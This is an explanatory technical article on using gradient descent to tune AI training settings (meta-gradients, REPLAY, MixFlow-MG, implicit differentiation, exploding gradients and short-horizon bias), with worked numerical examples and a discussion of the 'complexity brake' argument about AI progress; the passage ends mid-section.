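# Using gradient descent to make AI design decisions

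## Training weights and choosing designs as two nested loops

A neural network is a mathematical function that contains a large number of adjustable values, its weights. The weights determine what the network produces from a given input, for instance which label it attaches to a photograph or which word it puts next in a sentence. Nobody sets them by hand. A training program starts from random weights, runs the network on a collection of examples (the training set) and computes the loss, a single number that is high when the outputs are bad and low when they are good. It then computes the gradient of the loss, a list of slopes with one entry per weight. Each slope is the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight went up slightly and all the others stayed where they were. Moving every weight a short way against its slope lowers the loss. This procedure is gradient descent, and training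 consists of repeating it, often many thousands of times. With θ for the weights, L for the loss, ∇L for its gradient and α for the learning rate, a number that scales the length of each move, one step is

θ₁ = θ₀ − α∇L(θ₀)

In standard training, gradient descent finds only the weights. Developers must first choose the learning rate, the training data, the architecture (how many layers the network has and how they connect) and the update formula. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025) describes how they usually do this: they try a few standard options, or a grid of values, and keep whatever gives the best model. This tests very few of the possible choices. A pool of n candidate examples has 2ⁿ possible training sets, which is more than 10³⁰ for a pool of only 100. Since the 1990s, and much more actively since about 2015, researchers have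 also tried to make such choices by gradient descent.

Settings of this kind are called hyperparameters, which *Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning* (Franceschi, Donini and colleagues, 2024) defines as variables that configure the behaviour of a learning algorithm. They can matter as much as the choice of method. The paper describes a 2015 experiment in classifying product reviews as favourable or unfavourable. Automatic tuning of seven hyperparameters brought logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers in use, to 91.56% accuracy. Two convolutional neural networks that were then the state of the art reached 91.58% and 92.22%. Tuning also raised the win rate of AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, from 50% to 66.5% in self-play games.

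The weights have adapted to the training set, so the error measured there is too low. To compare hyperparameter settings, developers therefore hold back some data from training, called the validation set, and use the validation loss, which is the trained model's loss on those examples. After many comparisons, the settings will have adapted to the validation set too, so an unbiased final measurement requires a third set that was used neither to train the weights nor to choose the settings.

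### The inner loop and the outer loop

Tuning wraps one optimisation problem around another. The inner loop is ordinary training, which adjusts the weights to lower the training loss. The outer loop changes the inner loop's setup and evaluates each change by the resulting model. Anything the outer loop adjusts is a metaparameter. Examples include a learning rate, the importance given to a particular training example, a number that describes part of an architecture, and a weight inside a second, smaller network that computes the main network's updates.

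Mathematicians call such an arrangement a bilevel problem. With η for the metaparameters and V for the validation loss, it reads

minimise V(θ*(η), η) over η, where θ*(η) is the θ that minimises L(θ, η)

In the formula, θ*(η) stands for the weights that reach the lowest training loss available under settings η. The outer minimisation looks for the η that gives the best score on the validation data. The second η inside V allows for settings that affect the score directly as well as through the weights; a learning rate affects it only through the weights. Kemaev, Calian and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Meta-Learning via Mixed-Mode Differentiation*, point out that everyday practice is a special case of this formula. A developer who tries three learning rates and keeps the best is carrying out the outer minimisation by hand.

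Adjusting θ and η together by gradient descent on the training loss fails. Franceschi and colleagues show why with the example of regularisation, which adds a penalty to the training loss to stop the weights from growing large and fitting noise in the data. A hyperparameter sets the strength of the penalty. Minimising the training loss over this hyperparameter as well would always select the weakest penalty allowed, whatever the data, because a weaker penalty makes the total smaller. Since the penalty is meant to restrain the inner loop, choosing its strength requires a criterion from outside that loop.

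The formula simplifies training in two ways. Real training stops after some number of steps T, before the weights θ_T reach the exact minimum θ*, and gradient-based methods generally use θ_T in place of θ*. Neural-network training losses are also non-convex, with many valleys, so where training ends up depends on where it began. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey, warns that following an outer gradient under these conditions may not solve the bilevel problem as a whole. Gradient descent on weights has no such guarantee either, yet it has worked extremely well, so the warning alone is little reason to expect outer gradients to fail in practice.

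### What a gradient saves

The simplest way to find a slope is to nudge one setting, evaluate again and see how much the result changed. For n settings, that takes n + 1 evaluations, one at the starting point and one per nudge. *Automatic Differentiation in Machine Learning* (Baydin, Pearlmutter and colleagues, 2015) calls this growth with n the main obstacle to using the method in machine learning, where n can be in the millions or billions.

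Reverse-mode automatic differentiation obtains all n slopes together. Any program that computes a number is a sequence of elementary operations, such as additions and multiplications, whose slopes are easy to work out. The technique runs the program forwards and stores the intermediate results, then goes through the operations in reverse order and combines their slopes by the chain rule. Backpropagation, the standard way of training neural networks, is this technique applied to a network's loss.

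A product of three numbers shows how the backward pass saves computation. Let f = x₁x₂x₃, with x₁ = 2, x₂ = 3 and x₃ = 4. The forward pass computes v = x₁x₂ = 6 and then f = vx₃ = 24. The backward pass first finds the slope of f with respect to x₃, which is v = 6, and the slope with respect to v, which is x₃ = 4. It then uses that 4 to compute the other two slopes, 4 × 3 = 12 for x₁ and 4 × 2 = 8 for x₂, so it works out the 4 once and uses it twice. With n factors, computing each slope separately takes on the order of n² multiplications, while the backward pass takes on the order of n.

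*How to Look Inside the Black Box* (Gasnikov, Gornov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of Yurii Nesterov's work, states the general theorem, known as the cheap gradient principle. If a program computes f in T elementary operations, then f and its entire gradient can be computed in at most C × T operations, where the constant C depends on the kinds of operation allowed and not on the number of inputs. Baydin and colleagues put the multiple at 2 to 3 in typical cases, and *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) puts it at about 4 to 5. Computing the derivatives with respect to all the inputs therefore takes roughly as much computation as a few evaluations of f. It takes more memory, because the backward pass needs the stored intermediate results. Gasnikov and colleagues note that when f comes from a physical measurement or somebody else's simulation package, there is no record of elementary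 operations to reverse, so the method can't be used.

Each evaluation in the outer loop is a complete training run, which is why using gradients to save computation is so attractive there. Franceschi and colleagues mention that training ResNet-50, a mid-sized image classifier, on a small standard dataset takes more than two hours on one rented cloud machine. With a thousand metaparameters, nudging them one at a time would take 1,001 runs, or more than 83 days on that machine, to learn which way to move each of them once. But Engstrom and colleagues observe that training is a computer program, so automatic differentiation applies to it too. This gives the meta-gradient, the derivative of the trained model's performance with respect to every metaparameter, also called a hypergradient when the metaparameters are hyperparameters. In theory, computing it takes a small multiple of the computation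 for one run. In practice, doing so for a whole training run requires a formidable amount of memory, and Engstrom and colleagues say that earlier gradient-based methods had been limited to fairly small settings.

A slope also exists only for settings that can change by small amounts, such as a learning rate. The number of layers in a network cannot go from 12 to 12.01. Black-box search easily handles whole numbers and yes-or-no choices, because it only tries settings and compares their scores. AlphaGo's tuning used one such method, Bayesian optimisation, which predicts from past trials which settings to try next. To use a gradient on whole-number or yes-or-no choices, researchers first have to replace them with continuous ones, a step called relaxation. For example, Engstrom and colleagues replace the choice of whether to include a training example with a choice of how much weight to give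 it.

### One step worked by hand

The smallest possible case has a single weight θ, a single metaparameter and one step of training. Training and validation use the same loss, ½hθ², to keep the arithmetic short. The curvature h, set to 2 here, measures how steeply the loss rises on either side of its minimum at θ = 0. Training starts at θ₀ = 1 with a learning rate α of 0.1.

The slope of the loss with respect to θ is hθ, which at the start is 2. One step of gradient descent gives

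θ₁ = 1 − 0.1 × 2 = 0.8

and the loss falls from 1 to ½ × 2 × 0.8² = 0.64. That completes the inner loop.

The outer loop needs to know how the 0.64 would have differed under a slightly different learning rate. The learning rate affects the loss only through θ₁, so the chain rule gives the answer as a product of two slopes. The loss after the step changes with θ₁ at the rate hθ₁ = 2 × 0.8 = 1.6. And θ₁ changes with α at the rate −hθ₀ = −2, because each extra unit of learning rate carries the weight a further 2 units down. The meta-gradient is

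1.6 × (−2) = −3.2

The derivative of the loss with respect to the learning rate is negative, so a higher rate would have lowered the loss, and the rate should rise. Repeating the step with a slightly higher rate confirms this. At α = 0.11, the step ends at 0.78 with a loss of 0.6084. Raising the rate by 0.01 therefore lowered the loss by 0.0316, a slope of −3.16. This check required a second training run, while the chain rule needed only quantities from the first.

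The outer loop now updates α by gradient descent, just as training updated θ. With an outer learning rate of 0.01, α moves from 0.1 to 0.1 + 0.01 × 3.2 = 0.132, and a new training run from θ₀ = 1 ends with a loss of about 0.54. Someone still has to choose the outer loop's own settings, such as this learning rate, but there are usually far fewer of them than the settings it adjusts.

The slope is accurate only near the point where it was measured. If it stayed at −3.2, the loss would reach zero at α = 0.3, but the true loss there is 0.16. The best learning rate for this one step is α = 0.5, which moves the weight exactly to the minimum. At higher rates the weight overshoots and the meta-gradient is positive, and above α = 1 the step increases the loss.

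### The complexity brake

The extent of this efficiency matters to an old dispute about whether progress in AI can speed up further progress. In 2011 Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and the computer scientist Mark Greaves argued in *MIT Technology Review* against the forecast, associated with the inventor Ray Kurzweil, that superhuman AI would set off runaway change by 2045. They called their main argument the complexity brake. In a passage quoted in the economist Arnold Kling's *The Complexity Brake*, they say that understanding a natural system gets harder as it advances, because scientists need more specialised knowledge and their theories become more complicated. Their main example is the brain.

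*Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near*, a summary by the AI forecasting research group AI Impacts, lays out the argument in steps. Human-level AI needs software as well as hardware, and the software could come from understanding the brain scientifically, duplicating brains, or building something equivalent from scratch. The brake slows the study of the brain. It also slows duplication, because a scan is of little use without knowing how the scanned parts behave. Building from scratch will be slow too, because the brake also affects AI research. AI Impacts found the case hard to assess, since Allen and Greaves described progress only qualitatively, and slow progress with much left to do does not by itself rule out human-level AI by a given date.

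Critics attacked the assumption that one must understand a mind to produce one. Cannon (2011), in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, based this objection on brain scanning, which would let engineers copy what they could not explain. Gradient descent provides much stronger evidence for the objection. In *The Bitter Lesson*, the computer scientist Richard Sutton (2019) accepted that the contents of minds are hopelessly complex but drew the opposite conclusion to Allen and Greaves: researchers should stop trying to write that complexity down and build only the methods that can find it. He cited chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, where systems that relied on search and learning overtook those that embodied human insight. Large language models have since strengthened the case. Developers keep training better ones, even though Dario Amodei, head of the AI company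 Anthropic, conceded in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that they cannot say precisely why their systems choose one word over another.

This seems a strong answer to the claim that capable software has to wait for a deep theory of cognition, but it covers only the weights. Amodei also lists what people still decide, which is the basic architecture, the broad type of data and the training algorithm. Those decisions belong to the outer loop, and a large part of AI research is about improving them. If finding the next good architecture or optimiser depends on understanding why the last one worked, the complexity brake could still apply there, however well gradient descent trains the weights. Sutton would accept search as a way around it, and search on the outer loop does work, but each trial takes a training run. A stronger reply needs an outer loop that improves designs much as the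 inner loop improves weights, using gradients for a great many decisions at once and no theory of why the changes help. That depends on whether a meta-gradient through a full-length training run is practical to compute and points in a useful direction, and on how many design decisions have a gradient at all.

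## Computing the gradient of a whole training run

The worked example differentiated a single training step. A real run has thousands of steps, and each one starts from the weights the previous one produced, so a change in a metaparameter affects the result through all of them. The chain rule still gives the exact derivative, but computing it takes a lot of memory because it needs every intermediate state of the run, in reverse order.

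### The backward recurrence

Engstrom and colleagues write training as one rule that the program applies again and again:

s(t+1) = h(s(t), z)

Here s(t) is the state after t steps. It contains the weights and anything else the update formula carries from one step to the next, such as a running average of past gradients. The function h is one training step on that step's batch of examples, and z is the metaparameters, written η in the bilevel formula. After T steps, the outer loop evaluates the validation loss V at s(T).

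Let a(t) be the derivative of V with respect to s(t). It gives the change in the final loss if somebody altered the state slightly after step t and then let training continue as before. At the end of the run, a(T) is an ordinary gradient, and one backward pass through the network computes it. At any earlier point, a small change in s(t) changes s(t+1) at the rate ∂h/∂s, and that change in s(t+1) changes the final loss at the rate a(t+1). Hence

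a(t) = a(t+1) · ∂h/∂s

with ∂h/∂s evaluated at s(t). Starting from a(T), this recurrence gives a(T−1), then a(T−2), and so on back to the start of the run.

The metaparameters act at every step. Changing z only in the step that produces s(t+1) would change the final loss at the rate a(t+1) · ∂h/∂z. The meta-gradient is the sum of these contributions:

dV/dz = a(1) · ∂h/∂z + a(2) · ∂h/∂z + … + a(T) · ∂h/∂z

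where each ∂h/∂z belongs to the state from which its step started.

Three steps of the earlier example show the recurrence at work. The loss there was θ², the weight started at 1 and the learning rate α was 0.1. Each step multiplies the weight by 1 − 2α = 0.8, so the weight goes from 1 to 0.8, 0.64 and 0.512, and the final loss is 0.262. The backward pass begins with a(3) = 2 × 0.512 = 1.024. Going back one step multiplies this by 0.8, which gives a(2) = 0.819 and a(1) = 0.655. A higher learning rate changes the weight that a step produces at a rate of −2 times the weight it started from, which is −1.28 for the third step, −1.6 for the second and −2 for the first. The contributions are

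1.024 × (−1.28) + 0.819 × (−1.6) + 0.655 × (−2) = −3.93

In this simple case, we can check the result against a formula. The final loss is (1 − 2α)⁶, and its slope at α = 0.1 is also −3.93.

A training step contains a gradient, so differentiating the step brings in second derivatives of the training loss. For plain gradient descent, ∂h/∂s equals I − αH, where I is the identity matrix and H is the Hessian, the table of second derivatives with one row and one column per weight. For a model with 2 billion weights, H would have 4 × 10¹⁸ entries. But the recurrence uses only the product a(t+1) · ∂h/∂s, which has as many entries as the state. The program computes this product without writing out the Hessian, by holding a(t+1) fixed and differentiating the single number a(t+1) · h(s, z) with respect to s.

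### What it would take to store the run

The backward pass uses the training states in reverse order, from s(T−1) to s(0), but training normally overwrites each state with the next. Saving the result of every elementary operation would solve this, but it would take terabytes even for training on MNIST, a small collection of handwritten digits, according to Engstrom and colleagues.

Differentiating one step at a time reduces this to the T states between steps, which is still too much to store. *Gradient-based Hyperparameter Optimization through Reversible Learning* (Maclaurin, Duvenaud and Adams, 2015) gives the example of a network whose weights take about one gigabyte and change tens of thousands of times, so their history takes tens of terabytes. Present models are larger, and Adam, a standard update formula, keeps two running averages for every weight, so each state holds three numbers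 per weight. At four bytes per number, one state of a 2-billion-weight model takes 24 gigabytes, and 10,000 states take 240 terabytes.

### Forward mode

One way to avoid storing the past is to carry the derivatives along as training proceeds. Franceschi, Donini and colleagues (2017), in *Forward and Reverse Gradient-Based Hyperparameter Optimization*, define Z(t) as the derivative of the state s(t) with respect to the metaparameters. It starts at zero, and each training step updates it:

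Z(t+1) = ∂h/∂s · Z(t) + ∂h/∂z

At the end, the meta-gradient is a(T) · Z(T). In the three-step example, Z goes from 0 to −2, then to 0.8 × (−2) − 1.6 = −3.2, then to 0.8 × (−3.2) − 1.28 = −3.84. Multiplying this last value by a(3) = 1.024 gives −3.93 again.

The method is exact, and its memory use does not grow with the length of the run. It also provides a derivative at every step, so the outer loop can adjust the metaparameters during training, even on an endless stream of data. Franceschi and colleagues tuned a speech-recognition network this way.

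The drawback of forward mode is the size of Z, which has one column for every metaparameter, each as long as the training state. *Gradient-based Hyperparameter Optimization Over Long Horizons* (2020) gives the memory required as the number of weights times the number of hyperparameters. A program can save memory by computing one column at a time, but each column then takes its own pass through training. Either way, the total computation grows with the number of metaparameters. Forward mode is a good choice for tuning a learning rate and a momentum setting. But in one experiment, Engstrom and colleagues adjusted 270,679 metaparameters, one for each training example, and forward mode would have needed a column for each.

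### Truncation

The program can also run the backward recurrence for only the last few steps. Memory use then depends on how many steps it keeps. In the three-step example, the last step alone gives −1.31 instead of −3.93, which has the right sign but a third of the size. *Truncated Back-propagation for Bilevel Optimization* (Shaban, Cheng and colleagues, 2018) gives conditions under which outer-loop descent on such partial gradients still converges. In the paper's experiments on hyperparameter tuning and meta-learning, going back a few steps often did about as well as the exact gradient, with far less memory and half the computation time.

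The more common form of truncation divides the run into short unrolls and makes an outer update after each one. Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026), in *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, used it to learn a weight for each training example. They cut training into K equal segments, differentiated through one segment, updated the example weights and continued training from the model's current state. One run then provides K outer updates instead of one, so each takes about 1/K as much compute. They used 1, 10 or 20 segments, depending on the experiment. Segments of only one or a few steps made the results significantly worse, which they suggest may explain some earlier failures of example weighting. Short unrolls give a biased gradient because they leave out the later effects of a change (see the next section).

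Driss and colleagues also saved computation by differentiating only through the training of a small model. They learned the example weights on a language model with 0.5 billion parameters, then reused them unchanged to train models of up to 7 billion parameters.

### Reversible learning

If training could run backwards, the program could recover each state from the one after it and would not have to store any. Maclaurin and colleagues showed in 2015 that this is possible for gradient descent with momentum, in which the weights θ move with a velocity v that averages past gradients:

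v(t+1) = γv(t) − (1 − γ)g(t)

θ(t+1) = θ(t) + αv(t+1)

Here g(t) is the gradient at θ(t), and the momentum setting γ is below 1. Given the later weights θ(t+1) and velocity v(t+1), the program subtracts αv(t+1) from θ(t+1) to recover θ(t). It then computes the gradient g(t) there and solves the first equation for v(t).

Reversing the run this way fails completely on a real computer. Multiplying the velocity by γ rounds away its last digits, and the reverse run magnifies that error by dividing by γ at every step. With γ = 0.9, the error grows about 38,000 times over a hundred reverse steps. Maclaurin and colleagues point out that this loss of information is unavoidable in principle. Successful training takes many different starting points to nearly the same end point, so the end point alone isn't enough to work out where the run began.

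Their solution was to store only the lost digits. They represented weights and velocities as whole numbers and γ as a fraction, such as 9/10. Dividing by 10 leaves a remainder, which the program adds to a buffer. Multiplying by 9 then leaves gaps between the possible results, and the program stores part of the buffer's contents in those gaps. On average, this takes log₂(10/9), or about 0.15, bits per number per step, compared with 32 bits for a full copy. That reduces memory use by a factor of about 200, or about 1,000 at γ = 0.98.

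The experiments were small. The best-known one trained a four-layer network on MNIST for 100 steps and tuned 800 learning rates, one for each combination of step, layer and parameter type. Engstrom and colleagues say the approach has not spread to large models because common methods, such as gradient descent without momentum, are not reversible, and because large-scale training software does not support the fixed-precision numbers the technique requires.

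### Implicit differentiation

The methods so far all follow the path that training took. If training reaches a minimum of the training loss L, the path no longer matters, and the derivative depends only on the shape of the loss around the end point. At a minimum θ*, the gradient of L with respect to the weights is zero. After a small change in z, the weights have to move so that it is zero again. This requirement determines how they move:

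dθ*/dz = −H⁻¹ · ∂²L/∂θ∂z

In this formula, H⁻¹ is the inverse of the Hessian, and ∂²L/∂θ∂z measures how the gradient of L with respect to the weights changes as z changes. Multiplying the result by ∂V/∂θ, the gradient of the validation loss with respect to the weights, gives the hypergradient.

For example, a model with one weight θ might have the training loss (θ − 1)² + ½zθ², where z is the strength of a penalty on large weights. The minimum is at θ* = 2/(2 + z), which is 0.5 when z = 2. There, the second derivative with respect to θ is 2 + z = 4, and the mixed derivative with respect to θ and z is θ* = 0.5, so the formula gives dθ*/dz = −0.5/4 = −0.125. Raising z to 2.1 moves the minimum from 0.5 to about 0.488, a rate of about −0.122, which is close to the formula's value.

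With one weight, inverting H means dividing by 4. For a neural network, as *Nystrom Method for Accurate and Scalable Implicit Differentiation* (2023) observes, even storing the Hessian is out of the question. Lorraine, Vicol and Duvenaud (2019), in *Optimizing Millions of Hyperparameters by Implicit Differentiation*, replaced the inverse with the first few terms of a Neumann series:

H⁻¹ ≈ α[I + (I − αH) + (I − αH)² + …]

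For H = 4 and α = 0.1, the series is 0.1 × (1 + 0.6 + 0.36 + …). The first three terms give 0.196, and the full sum is 0.25, the inverse of 4. Each further term requires one more product of H with a vector, which automatic differentiation can compute without forming H. Lorraine and colleagues proved that using i terms gives the same result as running the backward recurrence through i training steps that all take place at the minimum. These steps all use the same final weights, so memory use stays constant however many terms the program adds.

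This increased the number of hyperparameters that could be tuned from hundreds or thousands to millions. Lorraine and colleagues gave AlexNet, an image classifier, a separate penalty strength for each weight, more than 50 million in all, and tuned them until the network classified its 50 validation images perfectly. Accuracy on new images was much lower, so the experiment shows that the optimisation works at that scale, but not that having so many penalties is useful. In a more practical test on a language model with 13 million weights, tuning 1.7 million hyperparameters during training brought test perplexity, a measure of prediction error, to 66.1. Bayesian optimisation of seven hyperparameters reached 69.3 and took more than five times as long.

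The approximation worked well in these tests. In an experiment on learning useful distortions of training images, three Neumann terms led to 94.6% test accuracy, compared with 94.7% for differentiating through three training steps and 92.6% with no tuning. *Nystrom Method for Accurate and Scalable Implicit Differentiation* warns that the series can be numerically unstable, since it converges only if α is small enough for the Hessian. But Lorraine and colleagues had found it more stable than the main alternative, the conjugate gradient method.

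A more serious limitation is that the formula assumes training has converged and the Hessian has an inverse. Training of large networks generally stops short of a minimum, and Engstrom and colleagues note that the method is then no longer guaranteed to be correct. It also gives no useful gradient for settings that change the path of training without moving the minimum. In the three-step example, the minimum is at θ = 0 for every learning rate, so implicit differentiation returns zero, while the true derivative after three steps is −3.93. Tuning a learning rate or an update formula therefore requires one of the methods that follow the path.

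### REPLAY

The standard way to reduce memory use in automatic differentiation is checkpointing, which stores the state at only some of the steps and recovers the others by rerunning training from the nearest earlier stored state. Maclaurin and colleagues considered this in 2015 and judged that it would still take too much memory for large networks with thousands of training steps. In 2025, Engstrom and colleagues made it practical with REPLAY, an algorithm that uses nested checkpoints.

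For a run of 10,000 steps with k = 10 checkpoints per level, the program first trains to the end to obtain the final state and its slope a(10,000). It then trains again from s(0) and saves ten states 1,000 steps apart, from s(0) to s(9,000). Since the backward pass uses the latest states first, the program replays the last stretch from s(9,000) and saves ten states 100 steps apart. From s(9,900) it saves ten states 10 steps apart, and from s(9,990) it saves each of the ten states up to s(9,999). The program runs the backward recurrence through those ten states, then deletes them, replays the ten steps from s(9,980), and continues like this to the beginning of the run.

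REPLAY holds at most ten states at each of four levels at any moment, or 40 in all instead of 10,000. It trains the model about five times, once in the original run and about once more for each level. In general, it stores on the order of k · logₖ(T) states and runs training 1 + logₖ(T) times. For the 2-billion-weight model above, the states would take about 1 terabyte rather than 240. A larger k uses more memory but less time, so k = 100 would mean about 200 states and three runs.

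The result is exact if each replay reproduces the original states, so training must be deterministic, with the order of the data and every other random choice fixed in advance. The method also takes more computation than the five runs alone, because each step of the recurrence is a backward pass over a backward pass, which takes two to three times as many operations as an ordinary one. Engstrom and colleagues' implementation needs 32-bit arithmetic for this operation, and there is no equivalent of the specialised software that speeds up normal training. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) describes the computation required as comparable to that of training itself. That description is fair relative to the hundreds of thousands of runs that separate nudges would take, but REPLAY is still too expensive for a developer whose budget barely covers one training run.

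Engstrom and colleagues report using it on models of up to 2 billion parameters. The largest was Gemma-2B, a language model that they adapted with LoRA. LoRA trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed, so the training state was far smaller than the 24 gigabytes calculated above. They also trained an image-and-text model from scratch for 3,125 steps, but the metaparameters entered only at step 2,800, so the recurrence had to cover just the last tenth of the run. They did not differentiate through the full training of a large language model in either case.

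In *MAGIC* (2025), Ilyas and Engstrom later used exact meta-gradients to predict how a model's outputs would change if particular examples were missing from its training data. *GUILD* (2026) applied REPLAY to robot control to measure how much each recorded demonstration helps the finished controller.

### MixFlow-MG

REPLAY reduces the number of states in memory, but differentiating through a single step also takes memory, mainly for activations, the network's intermediate results. For a large model, one ordinary training step can already fill the accelerator chip's memory. MixFlow-MG, which Kemaev and colleagues developed at Google DeepMind, reduces the memory needed for each step by changing how the program multiplies by the Hessian.

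The backward recurrence multiplies a row vector v by the Hessian H. Standard software computes the product vH by using reverse mode twice. It runs the backward pass that produces the training gradient, records all the intermediate results, and then goes backwards through the recording. The recording takes up most of the memory.

The Hessian, however, is symmetric. Differentiating a smooth loss by two weights in turn gives the same result in either order, so vH and Hv contain the same numbers. For example, the loss θ₁²θ₂ has the gradient (2θ₁θ₂, θ₁²). At θ₁ = 1 and θ₂ = 3, its Hessian has the rows (6, 2) and (2, 0). With v = (1, 1), both products are (8, 2).

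The gain is possible because Hv is the rate at which the gradient changes as the weights move in the direction v, and forward mode can compute that rate during the gradient calculation itself. Alongside each number, the program computes that number's rate of change, and it can discard both once later steps no longer use them. This is called forward-over-reverse differentiation because it applies forward mode to a gradient that reverse mode computes. Forward mode was impractical for the whole run because it needed one column for each metaparameter, but here it needs only one column because there is only one direction, v.

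Existing software does not apply this shortcut automatically. Kemaev and colleagues rewrote the training step to take the gradient as a separate input, a change of only a few lines of code that exposes the Hessian product. They also saved the training gradients from the forward run so the backward pass doesn't have to recompute them. On graphics processors, the two changes depend on each other. For a language model with 489 million parameters, the standard version needed 180 gigabytes of memory, forward-over-reverse alone still needed 175, and the two changes together needed 55, which fits on one 80-gigabyte chip.

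Kemaev and colleagues tested three kinds of task (optimizing learning rates, initial weights or the weights given to training examples) on models of 57 to 306 million parameters. The working memory for each step fell by about three quarters or more in 80% of the configurations, and by more than a factor of 10 in the best. Computing time fell by up to 25%, with a median of 12%. The memory saving grew with the number of layers. In benchmarks with models of up to 16 billion parameters, it reached a factor of 10 on graphics processors and 23 to 25 on Google's chips.

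These figures exclude the memory for stored states, which MixFlow-MG does not reduce. Total peak memory in the large-model benchmarks fell by a factor of 4 to 6. Those benchmarks unrolled only two training steps, and longer unrolls would add more stored states. Kemaev and colleagues point out that their technique can be combined with logarithmic checkpointing, the idea behind REPLAY, and with Maclaurin and colleagues' reversal of updates, but they implemented neither combination.

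### The methods compared

In the table, a state is one full copy of the weights and the optimiser's running averages, and T is the number of training steps.

| Method | Memory | Compute | Exact? | Largest model reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Storing every state | T states | One run and one backward pass | Yes | Two-layer networks on MNIST, according to Engstrom and colleagues |
| Forward mode | One state-sized column per metaparameter | Grows with the number of metaparameters | Yes | A speech-recognition network, by Franceschi and colleagues |
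| Truncation | One state per step kept | Less than a full backward pass | No | 0.5 billion parameters, by Driss and colleagues |
| Reversible learning | One state, plus about 0.15 bits per number per step at momentum 0.9 | One run forwards and one backwards | Yes | A four-layer network on MNIST over 100 steps, by Maclaurin and colleagues |
| Implicit differentiation | Weights plus metaparameters, whatever the value of T | One Hessian product per Neumann term | Only at a minimum, with an exact inverse | AlexNet, with over 50 million hyperparameters, by Lorraine and colleagues |
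| REPLAY | About k · logₖ(T) states | 1 + logₖ(T) runs and one backward pass | Yes, if training is deterministic | 2 billion parameters, most of them fixed, by Engstrom and colleagues |
| MixFlow-MG | Stored states unchanged; working memory per step up to 25 times smaller | Up to 25% less time than the standard version | Yes | 16 billion parameters over two steps, in benchmarks by Kemaev and colleagues |

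## Why these gradients explode or mislead, and what replaces them

An exactly computed meta-gradient can still be useless for choosing the next setting. The three-step example gave a sensible slope because the run was short and the learning rate moderate. Over 100 steps, the same calculation can give a slope of almost zero or tens of billions.

### Exploding and vanishing gradients

On the loss ½hθ², each step of gradient descent multiplies the weight θ, and any small change to it, by 1 − αh, where α is the learning rate and h is the curvature. In the earlier example, h was 2. A learning rate of 0.05 therefore gives a factor of 0.9, and 100 steps shrink a change to about 0.00003 (0.9¹⁰⁰) of its original size. A learning rate of 1.05 gives a factor of −1.1, so the weight jumps across the minimum and lands further away every time, and 100 steps magnify a change about 13,800-fold.

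The meta-gradient contains the same powers. Starting from θ = 1, the loss after 100 steps is (1 − 2α)²⁰⁰, and its slope with respect to α is −400(1 − 2α)¹⁹⁹. The slope is about −0.0000003 at α = 0.05 and about 69 billion at α = 1.05. Both slopes have the right sign, since the best rate is 0.5. But with the outer learning rate of 0.01 used before, the outer loop would raise the first rate by 0.000000003 and lower the second by 690 million. The tiny update does little harm here, because the loss at α = 0.05 is already below a billionth, but the huge one moves the rate far past 0.5.

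In this example anyone would notice the trouble, because the run with the exploding gradient is itself diverging. A neural network can train well and still have an exploding meta-gradient. Metz, Maheswaranathan and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding and correcting pathologies in the training of learned optimizers*, wrote out the derivative of the final loss with respect to the learning rate:

−g(T) · [g(T−1) + (I − αH(T−1)) g(T−2) + (I − αH(T−1))(I − αH(T−2)) g(T−3) + …]

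Here g(t) and H(t) are the gradient and Hessian of the training loss at step t. The earlier a step is, the more factors multiply its contribution. Each factor stretches some directions in weight space and shrinks others. It stretches those where the curvature is above 2/α or negative, as on a ridge between two valleys. If the stretching continues, the product grows exponentially with the number of steps.

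To show what a ridge does, Metz and colleagues used a single weight w with the loss (w − 4)(w − 3)w², which has one minimum at w = 0 and a deeper one near 3.5. Training starts at −1.2, and the metaparameter is the momentum setting. With low momentum the weight settles at 0, and with somewhat more it rolls over the ridge to 3.5. With more still, it swings between the two minima before settling in one. After many training steps, the final loss is nearly a step function of the momentum setting. Its slope is enormous at the jumps and close to zero on the flat stretches, even where slightly more momentum would take the weight to the deeper minimum.

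The same thing happened when they trained a small network for 40 steps with Adam. They fixed every random choice and varied only the learning rate, between 0.1469 and 0.1484. The runs began almost identically and ended with drastically different weights.

Three years later, Metz, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Gradients are Not All You Need*, found similarly jagged losses when they differentiated through simulated robots and packed discs. They noted that such gradients are formally correct but may still be useless for optimisation. But when they varied the weights of a learned optimizer, a small network that computes weight updates, many random directions gave flat, well-behaved losses, and they picked their illustration of the instability from ten candidates.

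The best hyperparameter settings are typically near the border between settings where training succeeds and settings where it fails, so an outer loop that works well will move towards that border. In *The boundary of neural network trainability is fractal* (2024), Jascha Sohl-Dickstein trained networks with 16 hidden units on fine grids of hyperparameters and reported that the border showed new detail at every magnification. *Mapping the Edge of Chaos* (2025) describes similar borders for decoder-only transformers, the kind of network behind large language models.

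A lower learning rate brings every factor closer to 1 but slows training. *Leveraging chaotic transients in the training of artificial neural networks* (2025) measured how fast two runs with almost identical starting weights move apart, which depends on the same products of Jacobians. In the fully connected networks it tested, training was most efficient near the learning rate at which runs from every starting point became sensitive to small changes in their starting weights. *Scalar Representations of Neural Network Training Dynamics* (2026) reports that training reached 90% validation accuracy fastest in the same range of learning rates.

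### Short-horizon bias

Truncation keeps the products short, so a factor of 1.1 per step grows to only about 2.6 over ten steps. But an outer loop that measures only the next few steps will choose settings that suit those steps, even if they are bad for the whole run. Wu, Ren and colleagues (2018) showed in *Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization* that this leads the outer loop to choose learning rates that are far too low.

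They explained the bias with a noisy quadratic. Real training computes each gradient on a small batch of examples, which makes it noisy. The model imitates this with a quadratic loss whose minimum jumps to a random position at every step, around a fixed average. Let A be the expected squared distance of a weight from that average, and let the jumps have variance 1. One step of gradient descent changes A to

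(1 − αh)²A + α²h²

The first term is what remains of the old distance, and the second is new noise. A high learning rate speeds up progress along shallow directions, where h is small, but it keeps the weights jittering along steep ones.

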